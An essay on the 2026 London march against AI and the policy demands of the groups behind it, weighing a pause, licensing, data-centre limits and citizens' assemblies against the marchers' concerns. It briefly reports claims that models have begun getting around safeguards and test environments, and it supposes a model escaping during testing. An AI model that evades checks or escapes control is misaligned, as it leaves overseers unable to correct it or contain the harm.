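Andy, a musician on the march, told Transformer he would license AI and allow only legitimate uses, rather than ban it altogether. Several people the reporter met thought most uses were frivolous, such as making memes, and some feared that relying on the tools would harm people's ability to think. A more drastic suggestion was to stop anyone making a profit from AI. That would remove investors' main reason to fund the AI race, but governments and armies could continue developing AI without profits, and OpenAI began as a non-profit.

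The table below compares four policies with the marchers' concerns. For the pause, we generously assume that every developer in the world stops training frontier models tomorrow and nobody cheats, while existing models stay in use. The licensing scheme, the limit on data centres and the assembly are confined to Britain, where the marchers could hope to influence the law. The assembly would be free to reject a pause.

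| Concern | Frontier training stops | Only licensed uses | Limit on data centres | Binding assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Largely met, while the halt holds | Hardly | Hardly, unless worldwide | Only if it backs a pause that other countries join |
| Autonomous weapons | Hardly | Only if armed forces need a licence | No | Only if its decisions bind the armed forces |
| Lost jobs | Partly | Partly | Hardly | Depends on its decision |
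| Copied art | Hardly | Only if the licence covers training data | No | Depends on its decision |
| Replaced artists | Hardly | Partly | No | Depends on its decision |
| Corporate power | No, and perhaps worse | Partly | Hardly | Partly, whatever it decides |
| Children's mental health | No | Largely | No | Depends on its decision |
| Energy and water | Partly | Partly | Largely, within Britain | Depends on its decision |

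A halt to training does most for the people who fear extinction. It can't remove the danger entirely, because existing models would remain in use, and Landemore and Tang note that models have begun to find ways around safeguards and test environments. The later the halt, the more capable the models still in use would be.

A slowdown would do much less for the illustrators. Existing models have already been trained on their pictures, and a publisher could use those models for years. Developers could also keep training small image models, since imitating a watercolour doesn't require a frontier model. The passing lawyer would get partial relief. The software that sometimes writes better than he does would stop improving, but his firm might not yet be using everything it can already do. A teenager confiding in a chatbot would notice no difference.

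If companies stopped training frontier models but the number of users kept rising, they would still want new data centres, though probably fewer. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of electricity, and so does answering users' questions. According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, companies now invest in data centres partly to run existing AI for a growing number of users, and Hassabis spoke of having to "balance serving with training".

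A halt might even increase corporate power. If nobody could train a stronger model, the companies that owned the best existing ones would keep their lead without having to defend it. They might also lose investors who expected better models, so the outcome is uncertain, but a halt by itself wouldn't give the public more say.

Speed does contribute to several of these harms, however, so a halt would indirectly help with them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights warned that AI was developing so fast that it risked leaving governments and human rights protections behind. If no new models arrived, Parliament could write rules for chatbots that would still be current when they came into force. But Parliament would have to use the time, and many of the complaints were about products that had already been on sale for years.

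Andy's licences have roughly the opposite pattern. A regulator could refuse to license a chatbot that offers therapy to children, which is about as direct a remedy as anyone proposed. Protecting jobs would be harder, because a legitimate use can also destroy jobs. Software that writes up a doctor's notes saves the doctor time but may put a medical secretary out of work, and the regulator would have to decide which matters more. A licence would come too late to prevent extinction, because companies train and test a model before offering it to anyone. A model that escaped during testing would do its damage before the company had applied to sell it.

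A limit on data centres in Britain would protect the villages and rivers near the proposed sites. Companies could still serve British customers from abroad, which would move much of the environmental damage elsewhere without changing AI's effect on office jobs or the chatbots people use. If capacity became scarce, prices would rise and push out uses the marchers thought silly, such as making memes. Many of the uses they feared would continue, because firms using AI to save on wages are more likely to be able to pay the higher prices than people making memes.

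The binding assembly is the hardest demand to assess, because its members would decide what to do. Its existence would partly answer the complaint about democracy, even if members voted for more data centres. Whether it answered the marchers' other fears would depend on its members, who might have other priorities. In July 2025, the House of the People, an assembly set up by campaigners, brought together 85 people chosen by lottery. Members had almost 60 proposals by the end of the first day, according to the assembly's *The People's Charter*, and voted on a final set that included taxing wealth and ending arms sales to Israel. Its subject was much broader than AI, but even in an assembly on AI, a pause would have to compete with children's safety, artists' pay and other concerns. Members who accepted the argument about extinction might also doubt that Britain could do much about it.

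### Where the demands meet and where they clash

Both main organisers wanted governments to make decisions that companies now make for themselves. In its statement to the government, which MLex published two days after the march, the coalition asked for AI to be "made safe, and democratically controlled by the public". Neither goal is possible while each company sets its own pace and checks its own work, so inspectors with a legal right of access to the companies would serve both groups.

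A worldwide limit on data centres would also slow the growth in computing power that Hassabis expected to make the end of a long halt dangerous. People who want to protect rivers from data centres and people who want a pause because they fear extinction would therefore have good reasons to support the same treaty. A limit in Britain alone would not achieve this. The organisers do not seem to have used this overlap. Landemore and Tang join the two main demands more directly by proposing that a citizens' assembly representing humanity, independent of governments and laboratories, set the pace of frontier AI.

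Many of the smaller proposals are compatible with a pause but don't depend on one. A government could tax technology companies to fund mental health care, make developers pay illustrators and audit the platforms as Kent wanted, whether or not frontier training continued. Campaigners for these measures can march together without conflict, but achieving one measure would not help achieve the others.

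Some proposals would conflict in practice. A ban on profiting from AI could shrink the companies that the misery tax is meant to collect from. A campaigner against monopolies would normally oppose an agreement among the leading developers to stop competing. A treaty enforced by governments would ease that problem, but a private agreement between chief executives would not, and PauseAI addressed chief executives first.

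The most serious clash is between the two formal demands. The coalition asked the government to carry out whatever citizens' assemblies decide, but in its statement it also called for a global pause on frontier research. If an assembly heard the evidence and rejected a pause, the government could not meet both demands. Pull the Plug could accept the result, since it had asked only that the public decide. PauseAI would have to campaign against it, because the vote would not change how dangerous the models are.

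## The case for marching together

Neither PauseAI nor Pull the Plug could fill a London street alone, though each could have made its demands without the other. PauseAI's sign-up page promised that groups with different concerns would unite "to make all our voices louder". Supporters of the alliance also thought a mixed crowd could do things a larger crowd of like-minded people could not.

### Numbers

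The argument for marching in large numbers starts with politicians, and da Rui and Fournes make it in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. At a conference PauseAI held in the European Parliament in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont told them she agreed with them but needed more public support. They concluded that a good argument is not enough. A politician who takes on a fast-growing industry risks looking foolish, and if no voters have written to her about AI, she can believe the warning and still do nothing. Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares her to a fund manager, whose clients forgive losses when the whole market is down but leave if the manager loses money alone. A visible crowd of worried voters makes it safer for the politician to speak up.

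PauseAI would take a long time to gather such a crowd by itself. In his review of PauseAI UK's first year, Miller imagined protests doubling in size every seven months until a million people marched through Westminster. At that rate, growing from 300 people to a million would take nearly seven years. Miller did not mean seven months as a precise figure, and his scenario also included an AI disaster that suddenly brought people out. Still, anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years has a reason to look for allies.

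Transformer's reporter took a similar view of the march. The turnout was tiny by the standards of London's biggest protests, but the mix of people suggested that campaigners were forming links that could lead to a mass movement. Transformer saw the marchers' different motives, such as fear of mass extinction or of the end of artistic creativity, as both a challenge and an opportunity for the organisers. It would take "a broad church" to influence AI, let alone stop it, and the organisers' next test would be to hold the coalition together and expand it. Transformer doubted that citizens' assemblies would have much influence, because earlier movements had asked for them with little success, but thought the groups could build public pressure anyway.

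A broad message also keeps some people away. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes a July march in San Francisco with a single demand, similar to PauseAI's call for a pause in principle. Sloan admired the demand and would not have joined a march about the "diffuse concept of 'AI BAD'". One London marcher was open to joining PauseAI again, but probably not alongside another group they disliked (*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, 2026). A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that turnout had gone up and the message had suffered little.

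The volunteer was probably right about February, when Pull the Plug and the smaller groups brought at least a large minority of the crowd. But PauseAI's own march in November drew about 1,000 people, according to Mills, or roughly three times as many. (Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* put the turnout only in the hundreds.) A group can evidently grow without a broad alliance. However, public alarm about AI had risen sharply in September, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many people a joint march could have drawn in November. And 1,000 people are still too few to worry most governments.

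The theory that da Rui and Fournes rely on raises a harder problem. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that political leaders take notice of a movement when it shows worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Allies add numbers, and people whose own jobs are at stake may be more committed than people worried about future generations. But allies with other priorities make unity harder. Da Rui and Fournes also call for a broad church, but they mean people from across mainstream politics who share a concern about the race between AI laboratories. They want PauseAI to keep its distance from general hostility to AI, which was easy to find on the February march.

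A movement with varied members can still be united if they share a goal. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, says groups in the climate movement disagree about a great deal but all want to slow and reverse global warming. She is unsure whether groups concerned with AI could agree on a similar goal, but thinks regular meetings might help. PauseAI's separate American group lets people join for any reason, provided they accept its solutions.

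Campaigners in the United States tried something close to this on 20 October 2026. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists nurses, climate campaigners and women's groups as partners behind the demand "Freeze AI Now", along with Stop the AI Race, which organised the march Sloan joined. The same page quotes a warning that AI could kill all humans. A broad alliance can therefore make a specific demand and still mention extinction, although a list of partners doesn't show how many people walk out.

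Committing to one demand can also make it harder to adopt a better one. The writer Anton Leicht argues in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that people measure a movement's success by its specific demands, so changing them can feel like betrayal and split the movement. If experts found a better policy than a pause, PauseAI might struggle to switch. Da Rui and Fournes say they would back a better policy, but their members might not follow. Fournes sees an advantage in this rigidity, because politicians find it harder to take over a movement with a precise demand.

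### Whether the two sets of worries compete

Lurken told Transformer that campaigners could talk about both how AI already affects people's lives and "less likely but very serious scenarios", without playing one off against the other. She said the two sides needed to come together to make an impact.

The two worries are consistent, and Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions with the left at the American advocacy group Humans First, traces both to the same cause. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he describes jobs, surveillance and data centres as "symptoms" of a small set of investors and executives gaining enormous power while answering to nobody. Some safety campaigners connect the worries in a similar way through "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose influence step by step as AI takes over their work and then their decisions. An illustrator who loses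 commissions to software would be seeing an early stage of this.

McCoy's diagnosis leaves out part of what safety campaigners fear. A publicly owned laboratory that answered to Parliament could still lose control of its model if its engineers did not know how to control it. Making executives accountable would help only if the people they answered to took the danger seriously.

Lurken's words "less likely" also obscure a disagreement. In September, Miller told Foot without pausing that a 10 per cent chance of extinction was "somewhat optimistic". Someone who believes this can agree that algorithms discriminate and still want most of the speeches, and most of any meeting with a minister, to be about extinction. By contrast, sayyesdono called talk of uncontrollable AI the "worst possible popular front" and saw it as hype for the technology. The two sides can't settle this by agreeing that both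 kinds of harm are real, but they can still speak at the same march because neither has to give up its priorities to let the other speak.

### Jobs and weapons as a way in

Miller expected many people to care more about losing their jobs or about autonomous weapons than about extinction, because those dangers are already becoming visible and are easier to imagine. He welcomed these people partly because he considered their worries important in their own right and also "a good stepping stone" towards facing the risk of extinction. PauseAI UK presents all these dangers as points on one spectrum and says the world moves along it as AI becomes more powerful. For example, a translator who has watched software take over half her work may well ask what happens when it can do all of it, and then when it can do the work of generals and AI researchers.

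People with other worries about AI can also help safety campaigners without adopting their view. In the online discussion of Miller's announcement of the march, one defence of broad alliances was that these worries act as a "force multiplier" for policies that everyone wants. PauseAI UK's campaign for an AI liability bill is an example. If developers had to pay for harm their systems caused, a worker wrongly accused by software might get compensation, and a company might hesitate before releasing a dangerous model.

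PauseAI later built a campaign on the stepping-stone idea, called "AI is not just coming for your job". Da Rui and Fournes report that in France it produced three simultaneous demonstrations, six partner organisations, more than 70 testimonies and an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers. These figures show that the subject of work gets people to act, but they don't measure how many of those people went on to worry about extinction, as the stepping-stone argument predicts.

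A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated in a reply to da Rui and Fournes that roughly half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances. So other worries do bring people in, but many of them have not become as concerned about extinction, at least not yet. One former PauseAI worker has abandoned the recruitment argument.

During 2026, some people argued more strongly that campaigners should not open with extinction. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and worries mainly about extinction, told Transformer that campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". A technology founder new to AI safety argued that people act on harms that are specific, close to home and possible to stop. After the death of Molly Russell, a British girl whose father blamed Instagram's algorithm for showing her harmful content, public anger helped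 to produce the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the content that started the campaign. A law to protect children from chatbots might likewise create inspectors and reporting rules that governments could later use for frontier AI. The founder admitted that nobody had yet shown this would happen.

The founder also contrasted the 300 marchers in London with a petition of more than 1,800 signatures that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. That comparison is less persuasive because signing a petition takes less effort than marching, and the residents had to stop only one building, while PauseAI wants a worldwide treaty.

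Leicht objects that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns becomes an "omnicause", and that any law it wins will then leave out extinction. Transformer answers that extinction already ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll, so campaigners who worry about it may need allies to get it into a bill at all.

There is also evidence that campaigners can succeed by opening with extinction. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) recalls that people advised the campaign group ControlAI to concentrate on current issues. The group told British lawmakers about extinction instead, and after it had briefed more than 150 of them, 112 supported its campaign. According to Foot, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days in September. This followed news of AI agents hacking companies and a warning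 by Jacob Coxon that AI researchers earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

The lawmakers ControlAI briefed could get answers to their questions, and the public heard the warning after the hacking stories had made the danger less abstract. Both situations differ somewhat from that of a stranger hearing a slogan in the street. The best way to raise the subject probably depends on who is listening and what has just happened. This helps the case for an alliance, because illustrators, parents and machine learning engineers can raise it in different ways.

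### When different people agree

Fournes told the crowd that agreement among such different people was a reason to listen. He was treating their agreement, like agreement among witnesses, as evidence that they were right.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong such evidence can be. Suppose a group would call for a slowdown 60 per cent of the time if a slowdown were wise, and 40 per cent of the time if it were not. Someone who began at even odds should think a slowdown 60 per cent likely to be wise after hearing one group call for it. Fournes named six concerns. If six groups, one for each concern, independently called for a slowdown, each call would multiply the odds by 1.5, bringing them to about 11 to 1, or 92 per cent. But if five of the groups had copied the first, the probability would still be 60 per cent.

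Some of the February groups reached their views independently. An illustrator who learned about AI by losing commissions did not get her opinion from Bostrom, and many ethics campaigners reject his kind of reasoning. But a general distrust of big technology companies was common on the march, and several groups had roots in the climate movement. Opposition to Google's AI is weak evidence about AI when it comes from people who would oppose almost anything Google did.

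The evidence is weaker still because the marchers chose to attend. Someone who had studied the question and decided that AI should advance faster had no reason to come. A march against AI companies will be full of people who want them to slow down, whether or not slowing down is wise. In the example, both percentages would rise to nearly 100, and agreement among six groups, or even sixty, would be almost no evidence that the groups were right.

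Fournes's claim is more convincing as a point about the organisations. Safety and ethics campaigners had spent years criticising each other's priorities, so their decision to march together was surprising. But they may have joined forces because each needed more marchers, which would not show whether either was right.

In a later appeal for funds, Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who had come because of current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the closing assembly. That would have been better evidence, but the claim is probably wrong. Someone who had been there replied that people at the tables had listed their concerns without converging on anything, and that the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. This person supported the alliance and wanted PauseAI to talk more about extinction, so they had no obvious reason to play down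 agreement on a pause. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* does not mention any such agreement either.

Even real agreement on a policy would not confirm each group's reasons for wanting it. Suppose one neighbour wants a pub to close earlier because of the noise, and another because of drunk drivers. The council has two reasons to act, but drunk driving is not evidence that the pub is noisy. Similarly, the illustrators' complaint adds to the political case for slowing AI down, but it is not evidence that AI will cause extinction.

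The marchers also meant different things by "slow down". PauseAI wanted a pause, while Pull the Plug wanted citizens' assemblies, which could choose a slower pace or a faster one. Pull the Plug left both extinction and a pause out of its own invitation for December. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls for "greater democratic oversight and regulation" and objects to governments and technology companies making the decisions alone. PauseAI could agree with that objection, so the groups' agreement is better evidence that companies should not set the pace by themselves than that the pace should be slower.

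## The case that a broad march blurs the warning about extinction

Some of the people most afraid of extinction doubted that such a broad march would help prevent it. One was the participant who described the tables in the church hall and who writes as philh on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated the dangers of advanced AI. The march was philh's first protest.

In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, philh wrote that AI companies are worryingly close to building superintelligence and that everyone will die if they do. They might build it within five years, and philh would be surprised if it took fifty. Apart from that, philh expects AI to be good for people. A treaty to pause development would hurt the economy and need more government oversight than philh likes, but extinction would be worse. So philh came to support PauseAI's demand and had little sympathy for many of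 the other complaints on the march.

### What a first-time protester objected to

philh wrote that it felt good to walk in a crowd where many people seemed to be against "committing suicide as a species", and that Fournes's speech was good but most of the others were "frankly dumb". One speaker, probably Kent, criticised monopolies and companies' duty to their shareholders. philh objected that this had nothing to do with OpenAI or Anthropic, since neither had a monopoly or was listed on a stock exchange. The objection was a little unfair, because three of the four offices on the route belonged to Google or Meta, which are both listed.

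Other complaints are harder to answer. One speaker objected that nuclear reactors would power new data centres, and seemed to assume everyone there disliked nuclear power. A host kept returning to threats to children, women and girls. Someone said that Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon, although the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had just declared the company a supply chain risk for refusing. Somebody was also handing out leaflets against designer babies, though philh didn't blame the organisers for that.

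The chants were just as mixed. "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" was what philh had come for. During "Pull the plug!" philh stayed silent to avoid promoting the group of that name, and "Stop the slop!" was about a problem that doesn't worry philh. "CEOs, back in the basement! Techbros, back in the basement!" was just an insult, and it made philh angry.

philh wrote that the march as a whole felt like "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing", and explained in a footnote that the main problem was "generic". A commenter compared this to a hypothetical protest by a few people who want to close mink farms because the animals could spread a dangerous flu. The protest turns into one against factory farming in general. The commenter, a vegetarian, would agree with most of the speeches but still think the protest had gone wrong, because nobody watching would learn about the flu.

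A speaker affects the tone of a march more than a marcher does. If philh was right that PauseAI's partners supplied most of the speakers, PauseAI could have brought half the marchers and still had much less than half the speaking time. Its marchers would then have added to the size of an event whose message other people had chosen.

For that reason, philh planned to judge the day partly by its press coverage. It would feel worthwhile if the reports were about extinction, but not if they were about bad billionaires. The coverage was mixed. Evans opened his column with a speaker asking whether the crowd could trust "the tech bros with our data", but he also reported the chant about everyone dying. Global Action Plan counted the march as a protest about data centres and did not mention the call for a pause.

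In the end, philh still felt broadly positive about PauseAI and might join another of its protests, but probably not one organised jointly with a group philh disliked. In the essay, philh calls it important for groups to cooperate where their interests overlap, but did not feel that the other side had cooperated. One of the organisers, Matilda da Rui, is a friend, and philh showed her the essay before publishing it.

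This is one person's reaction. Another LessWrong user who marched that day had expected to feel conflicted but came away with more trust in Miller and da Rui. They partly agreed about the speeches. The speech they remembered best was by a man outside Google who praised an app that identifies birds by their song.

MIT Technology Review's reporter thought the wide range of interests might explain why the march conveyed so little urgency. That is plausible, because people who are also complaining about slop do not look as if they expect to die. But PauseAI UK also tries to look calm. In *one year of pauseai uk*, Miller says the group uses positive imagery and a more measured tone than most campaign groups to attract people who are not very political. A march by PauseAI alone might therefore have seemed just as relaxed.

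### Whether the reasons for support matter

When Miller announced the march on LessWrong, one commenter raised a more strategic objection. The commenter thought the main difficulty was getting people to understand a few facts about AI. Models are steadily becoming more capable, and the companies are trying to build a system that surpasses every human, partly by having AI improve itself. Nobody can reliably control what goals such a system would have. Competition pushes every company and country to keep going, so they can only slow down together.

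These facts are hard to get across because listeners tend to picture a better chatbot when they hear "superintelligence", while the commenter means a system that could automate science and outmanoeuvre its opponents. Even people who work at AI companies often make this mistake. Talking about present harms without linking them to the problem of control makes the mistake easier to make, because all those harms come from the kind of AI that listeners already know.

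The commenter would have felt differently if there were already effective policies that politicians could realistically pass, because then having many supporters would be enough. But the policies that would help are drastic, such as a pause negotiated with China or a ban on private individuals owning more than eight GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

The second idea appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on the site, suggests a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip. Few people would notice the limit, because nine H100s would cost at least $270,000. The page argues for setting it this low because a limit that is too loose could kill everyone, while one that is slightly too strict would hamper a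 few interesting projects.

Someone who does not believe the last part has no reason to accept such a law. Their support for a pause can easily disappear when a milder policy deals with their own reason for wanting one. A minister might meet ten campaigners calling for a pause, five because they fear extinction and five because they fear for their jobs, and offer a retraining fund and a rule that employers must consult staff before introducing AI. The five worried about their jobs might reasonably go home satisfied, but the other five would have gained nothing, and the minister would now think of AI as an employment issue.

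The argument depends on how useful modest policies are. PauseAI UK supports some of them, such as making developers liable for harm, both for their direct effect on safety and because campaigning for them gives it more influence. Allies who want only modest policies are worth having if those policies reduce the danger a little or make stricter ones easier to pass, but they are much less useful if only a worldwide halt will work.

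Allies might also win something harmful. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that a coalition of everyone who opposes AI would end up fighting over systems such as image generators, which pose no threat to human survival. Stricter copyright rules might even help the largest companies, which can afford to license pictures and text, while small independent research groups depend on free collections of data. Another person replied that they had met the head of an Australian voice actors' association and that the two had agreed on many points, including the need for a government AI safety institute. So artists' representatives can support safety measures, but they would have to ask for them alongside payment for artists.

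Another person who replied to Miller attacked Pull the Plug's demand for binding citizens' assemblies. They argued that the public has been so wrong about vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power that letting it decide would probably be a disaster. Someone else pointed out that members of a citizens' assembly spend days hearing from experts and usually reach reasonable policies. This is a good reason for anyone who thinks accurate understanding is the main obstacle to like the idea, since a few dozen members would learn far more about superintelligence than anyone could from a placard.

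### The case for naming extinction first

Soares had already argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that campaigners who fear extinction should say so plainly. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to include stronger rules. Legislators weakened the bill further before passing it, and the governor vetoed it.

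One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that an even milder version might have become law. Soares thought its mildness had made people suspicious, because supporters who really believed that everyone might die would have asked for more than annual reports. He thought politicians had taken it for an ordinary attempt to regulate a new industry, perhaps to benefit the companies already in it. He admitted that the veto fitted both explanations.

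He had better evidence that influential people will listen to a blunt warning. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern any of them raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might wipe people out, starting in as little as three years. When Soares and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals about their book, five praised it strongly. But these people were talking privately or had time to read a book, unlike a passer-by on York Way.

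In the discussion below the essay, Soares listed several drawbacks of talking about other dangers because they seem more acceptable. It takes time away from the real concern and confuses people trying to understand the situation. It can also make enemies of people who agree about extinction but disagree about the lesser issue. This last drawback fits philh, a supporter of a global pause who stopped enjoying the march partly because a speaker opposed nuclear power.

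But Soares was criticising people who hide their main fear, and PauseAI did not do that. It put its demand for a pause on its placards, and its leaders spoke about extinction. Pull the Plug's supporters weren't hiding anything either, because jobs and art were their main concerns. His advice covers what PauseAI should say on a joint march, but it doesn't rule out holding one. In a footnote he even suggests telling a sceptical senator that they can work together where their interests overlap.

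### Conflationary alliances

Another LessWrong user replied to Miller with a worry about "conflationary alliances", groups that hold together because their members use the same word for different things. Critch (2023) introduced the term in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, after asking people what they meant by "consciousness".

Over about ten years, Critch had roughly thirty long conversations about consciousness, mostly with academics. He remembered 17 different answers about what it meant. Some people meant the ability to examine their own thoughts, others meant pleasure and pain, and others meant being awake. More than four-fifths of those he told about the other answers seemed surprised. Yet nearly everyone he spoke to valued whatever they meant by the word, so they could agree that conscious beings deserve protection.

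Such an alliance grows because of the confusion, since each additional meaning brings in the people who care about it. If someone then insists on a definition, the members discover that they want different things and may split up. Groups without a definition therefore tend to last longer, even if nobody avoids one on purpose.

The interviews are weak evidence because Critch took few notes and reported the answers from memory. Some readers also objected that his method could not support his conclusion about consciousness. But the general idea does not depend on the interviews, and it applies easily to King's Cross, where "slow down" had several meanings and "safe" could refer to superintelligence or to a teenager's phone. The church hall assembly also avoided a vote that would have shown how many people wanted what.

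Critch did not think every broad coalition has to work this way. In *Conflationary Alliances*, an introduction to his writing on the subject, he says he tries not to build alliances on a confused word unless he is willing to say openly that people may mean different things by it and that all the meanings deserve to be taken seriously. Fournes partly did this in his speech, acknowledging that the marchers had different reasons for saying "slow down" but not mentioning that they also meant different things by it.

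The organisers' written demands were more open, because anyone who read both sign-up pages could see the difference. So the term fits the slogan better than it fits the alliance. The danger would increase if the groups dropped their separate demands for the sake of unity.

### A former PauseAI worker's change of mind

Below Soares's essay, a recent biomedicine graduate suggested starting with jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power, so that people would be readier to hear about extinction later. Someone who had spent about a year at PauseAI Global replied that they used to believe this but no longer did.

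Their original view came from a comparison with veganism. They thought that people who give up animal products for environmental reasons usually come to accept the moral arguments too, so people who supported a pause for any reason would eventually accept the argument about extinction. Since more people would listen to the other reasons, starting with those seemed more efficient than starting with extinction.

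In practice, few people joined. The worker persuaded the organisers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. PauseAI also ran a few media campaigns about copyright, which attracted little attention. The worker was still not sure why, but added that even success would have taken the organisation in the wrong direction.

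The worker now thought extinction should be "front-and-centre" in everything PauseAI did. The group could still protest about something in the news, as it had outside Google DeepMind in June 2025 over the company's broken safety commitments. Those commitments probably would not decide whether humanity survived, but the signs, speeches and comic sketch all presented extinction as a major reason to care about them. The worker considered even this a compromise.

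The experience is evidence that recruiting through other issues is difficult. It is much weaker evidence about whether recruits come to worry about extinction, because there were hardly any recruits to observe. Sharing posts in a Facebook group is also a poor test of a real alliance. The illustrators on the February march had come to an event that addressed their own complaint, and one had spent six hours on a flag. They might never worry about extinction, but the coalition brought them to the same march as people who could explain the risk.

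### How supporters of the alliance reply

Bailey, the full-time PauseAI volunteer who told philh that turnout had gone up with little harm to the message, agreed with much of the essay. But the march was mainly for the general public and journalists, and for the politicians who hear from them, rather than for LessWrong. Most people have hardly thought about superintelligence, and their first response is to look for a reason not to think about it. Bailey has suggested elsewhere that this is partly because people are reluctant to think about death. If so, a march where every speaker talked about dying might lose many listeners before they had understood the argument.

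This is a fair answer to the complaint that philh did not enjoy the day, but a weaker one to the complaint about the message. A LessWrong reader can hear ten speeches about data centres and still know what PauseAI wants, but the public had no other way to learn what the march was about.

Bailey also called disempowerment, the loss of human control over decisions, a "coherent on-ramp" to existential risk. This works well for some harms. A speaker could begin with a worker whom software has wrongly flagged for discipline, move on to a manager who no longer understands the software's decisions, and end with a government that cannot overrule its own systems. The LessWrong commenter who objected to present-day harms made an exception for those linked to the problem of control, so the commenter and Bailey might agree about such a speech. But someone has to explain the connection, and it is hard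 to see how anyone would connect nuclear power or the theft of illustrations to a loss of control.

In answer to the argument about drastic policies, da Rui and Fournes expect experts to explain superintelligence to politicians in private meetings, and the crowd to show that voters care. On this view, a minister could learn about extinction from a briefing and draw courage from marchers who had mostly come about their jobs. But da Rui and Fournes also need the crowd to look united. If the minister saw placards about slop, the briefing and the march might seem to be about different things.

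They accept that a mass movement could drift or turn against AI in general and end up doing harm, and say that PauseAI has organised itself to prevent this. Miller's precaution for the joint march was separate branding, and philh's reaction suggests that it partly worked. philh mostly blamed Pull the Plug and its allies, and remained willing to march with PauseAI. The branding protected PauseAI's reputation with someone who knew the difference between the groups, but the march as a whole still felt generic.

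PauseAI would not have completely solved the problem by marching alone. According to one commenter, the best speaker at its protest outside OpenAI's offices in March 2024 was a woman who condemned AI companies for violence against Palestine. The commenter thought this was bound to happen because experienced protesters are mostly on the left and know how to hold a crowd. PauseAI can choose its speakers more carefully at its own events, but it still needs good ones.

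Supporters can also change what is chanted by joining the march. Another marcher, disappointed by how little the crowd was saying about superintelligence, proposed the chant "Anyone builds it we all die, it is time to pause AI" near the front. It caught on to some extent, though philh never heard it, and the marcher thought their attendance had been worthwhile only because of it. It may have been the chant that Evans heard.

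Losing people like philh could still hurt PauseAI. Miller wrote that many of its members had never taken part in grassroots campaigning, which he considered a strength because it made the group more appealing to people who are not very political. Someone at their first protest is likely to notice slogans that regular marchers ignore. In *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an American organiser found that nearly everyone had come because they knew someone else who was going. If London is similar, when one marcher stays home next time, a few friends may stay home too.

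In the days after the march, PauseAI UK's members took up one of the complaints and argued at length in their group chat about whether to say "techbro". One commenter thought the opponents of the word had won. Whatever PauseAI UK decided, Pull the Plug's supporters would still be free to chant it at the next joint march.

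## The case against joining campaigners who warn of extinction

philh heard too little about extinction on the march, but the blogger sayyesdono heard too much. sayyesdono thought the speakers and organisers kept repeating the companies' own claims, praising AI as transformative and suggesting how great it could be with moderation. Warnings about uncontrollable AI sounded like more of the same, because they also tell people that the product is astonishingly powerful.

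sayyesdono also thought these warnings had nothing to do with the places where most people come across AI. A warehouse worker is more likely to meet it as software that sets the pace of work. The speakers hardly explained what AI is, which for sayyesdono is a marketing term covering many different technologies. This matters for a joint campaign, because a camera that recognises faces and a frontier language model do different kinds of damage and need different laws. A speaker who says "AI" could kill everyone is not talking about the camera.

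sayyesdono also saw no point in asking the companies to prove their morality by embracing regulation, since they "exist and thrive in a system which would have them be nothing else". That is a fair objection to asking chief executives to endorse a pause, but a weaker one to regulation, which doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. PauseAI partly agrees, because its demand assumes that no company will stop while its rivals carry on.

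philh and sayyesdono made opposite complaints about the same speeches. Each probably noticed whatever was most annoying, so neither is a good guide to how much time the speakers gave each subject.

### From the pause letter to Bletchley Park

sayyesdono's objections go back at least to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month halt. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, soon replied. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, they blamed present harms on the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. A passage quoted by Axbom (2023) shows that they were not surprised to see such a letter from the institute,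 which they associated with dreams of colonising space, but were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it.

In May, hundreds of industry leaders signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in the Popular Science article *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, made the case at greater length in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. They saw the real threats as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and software that cheats workers of their wages.

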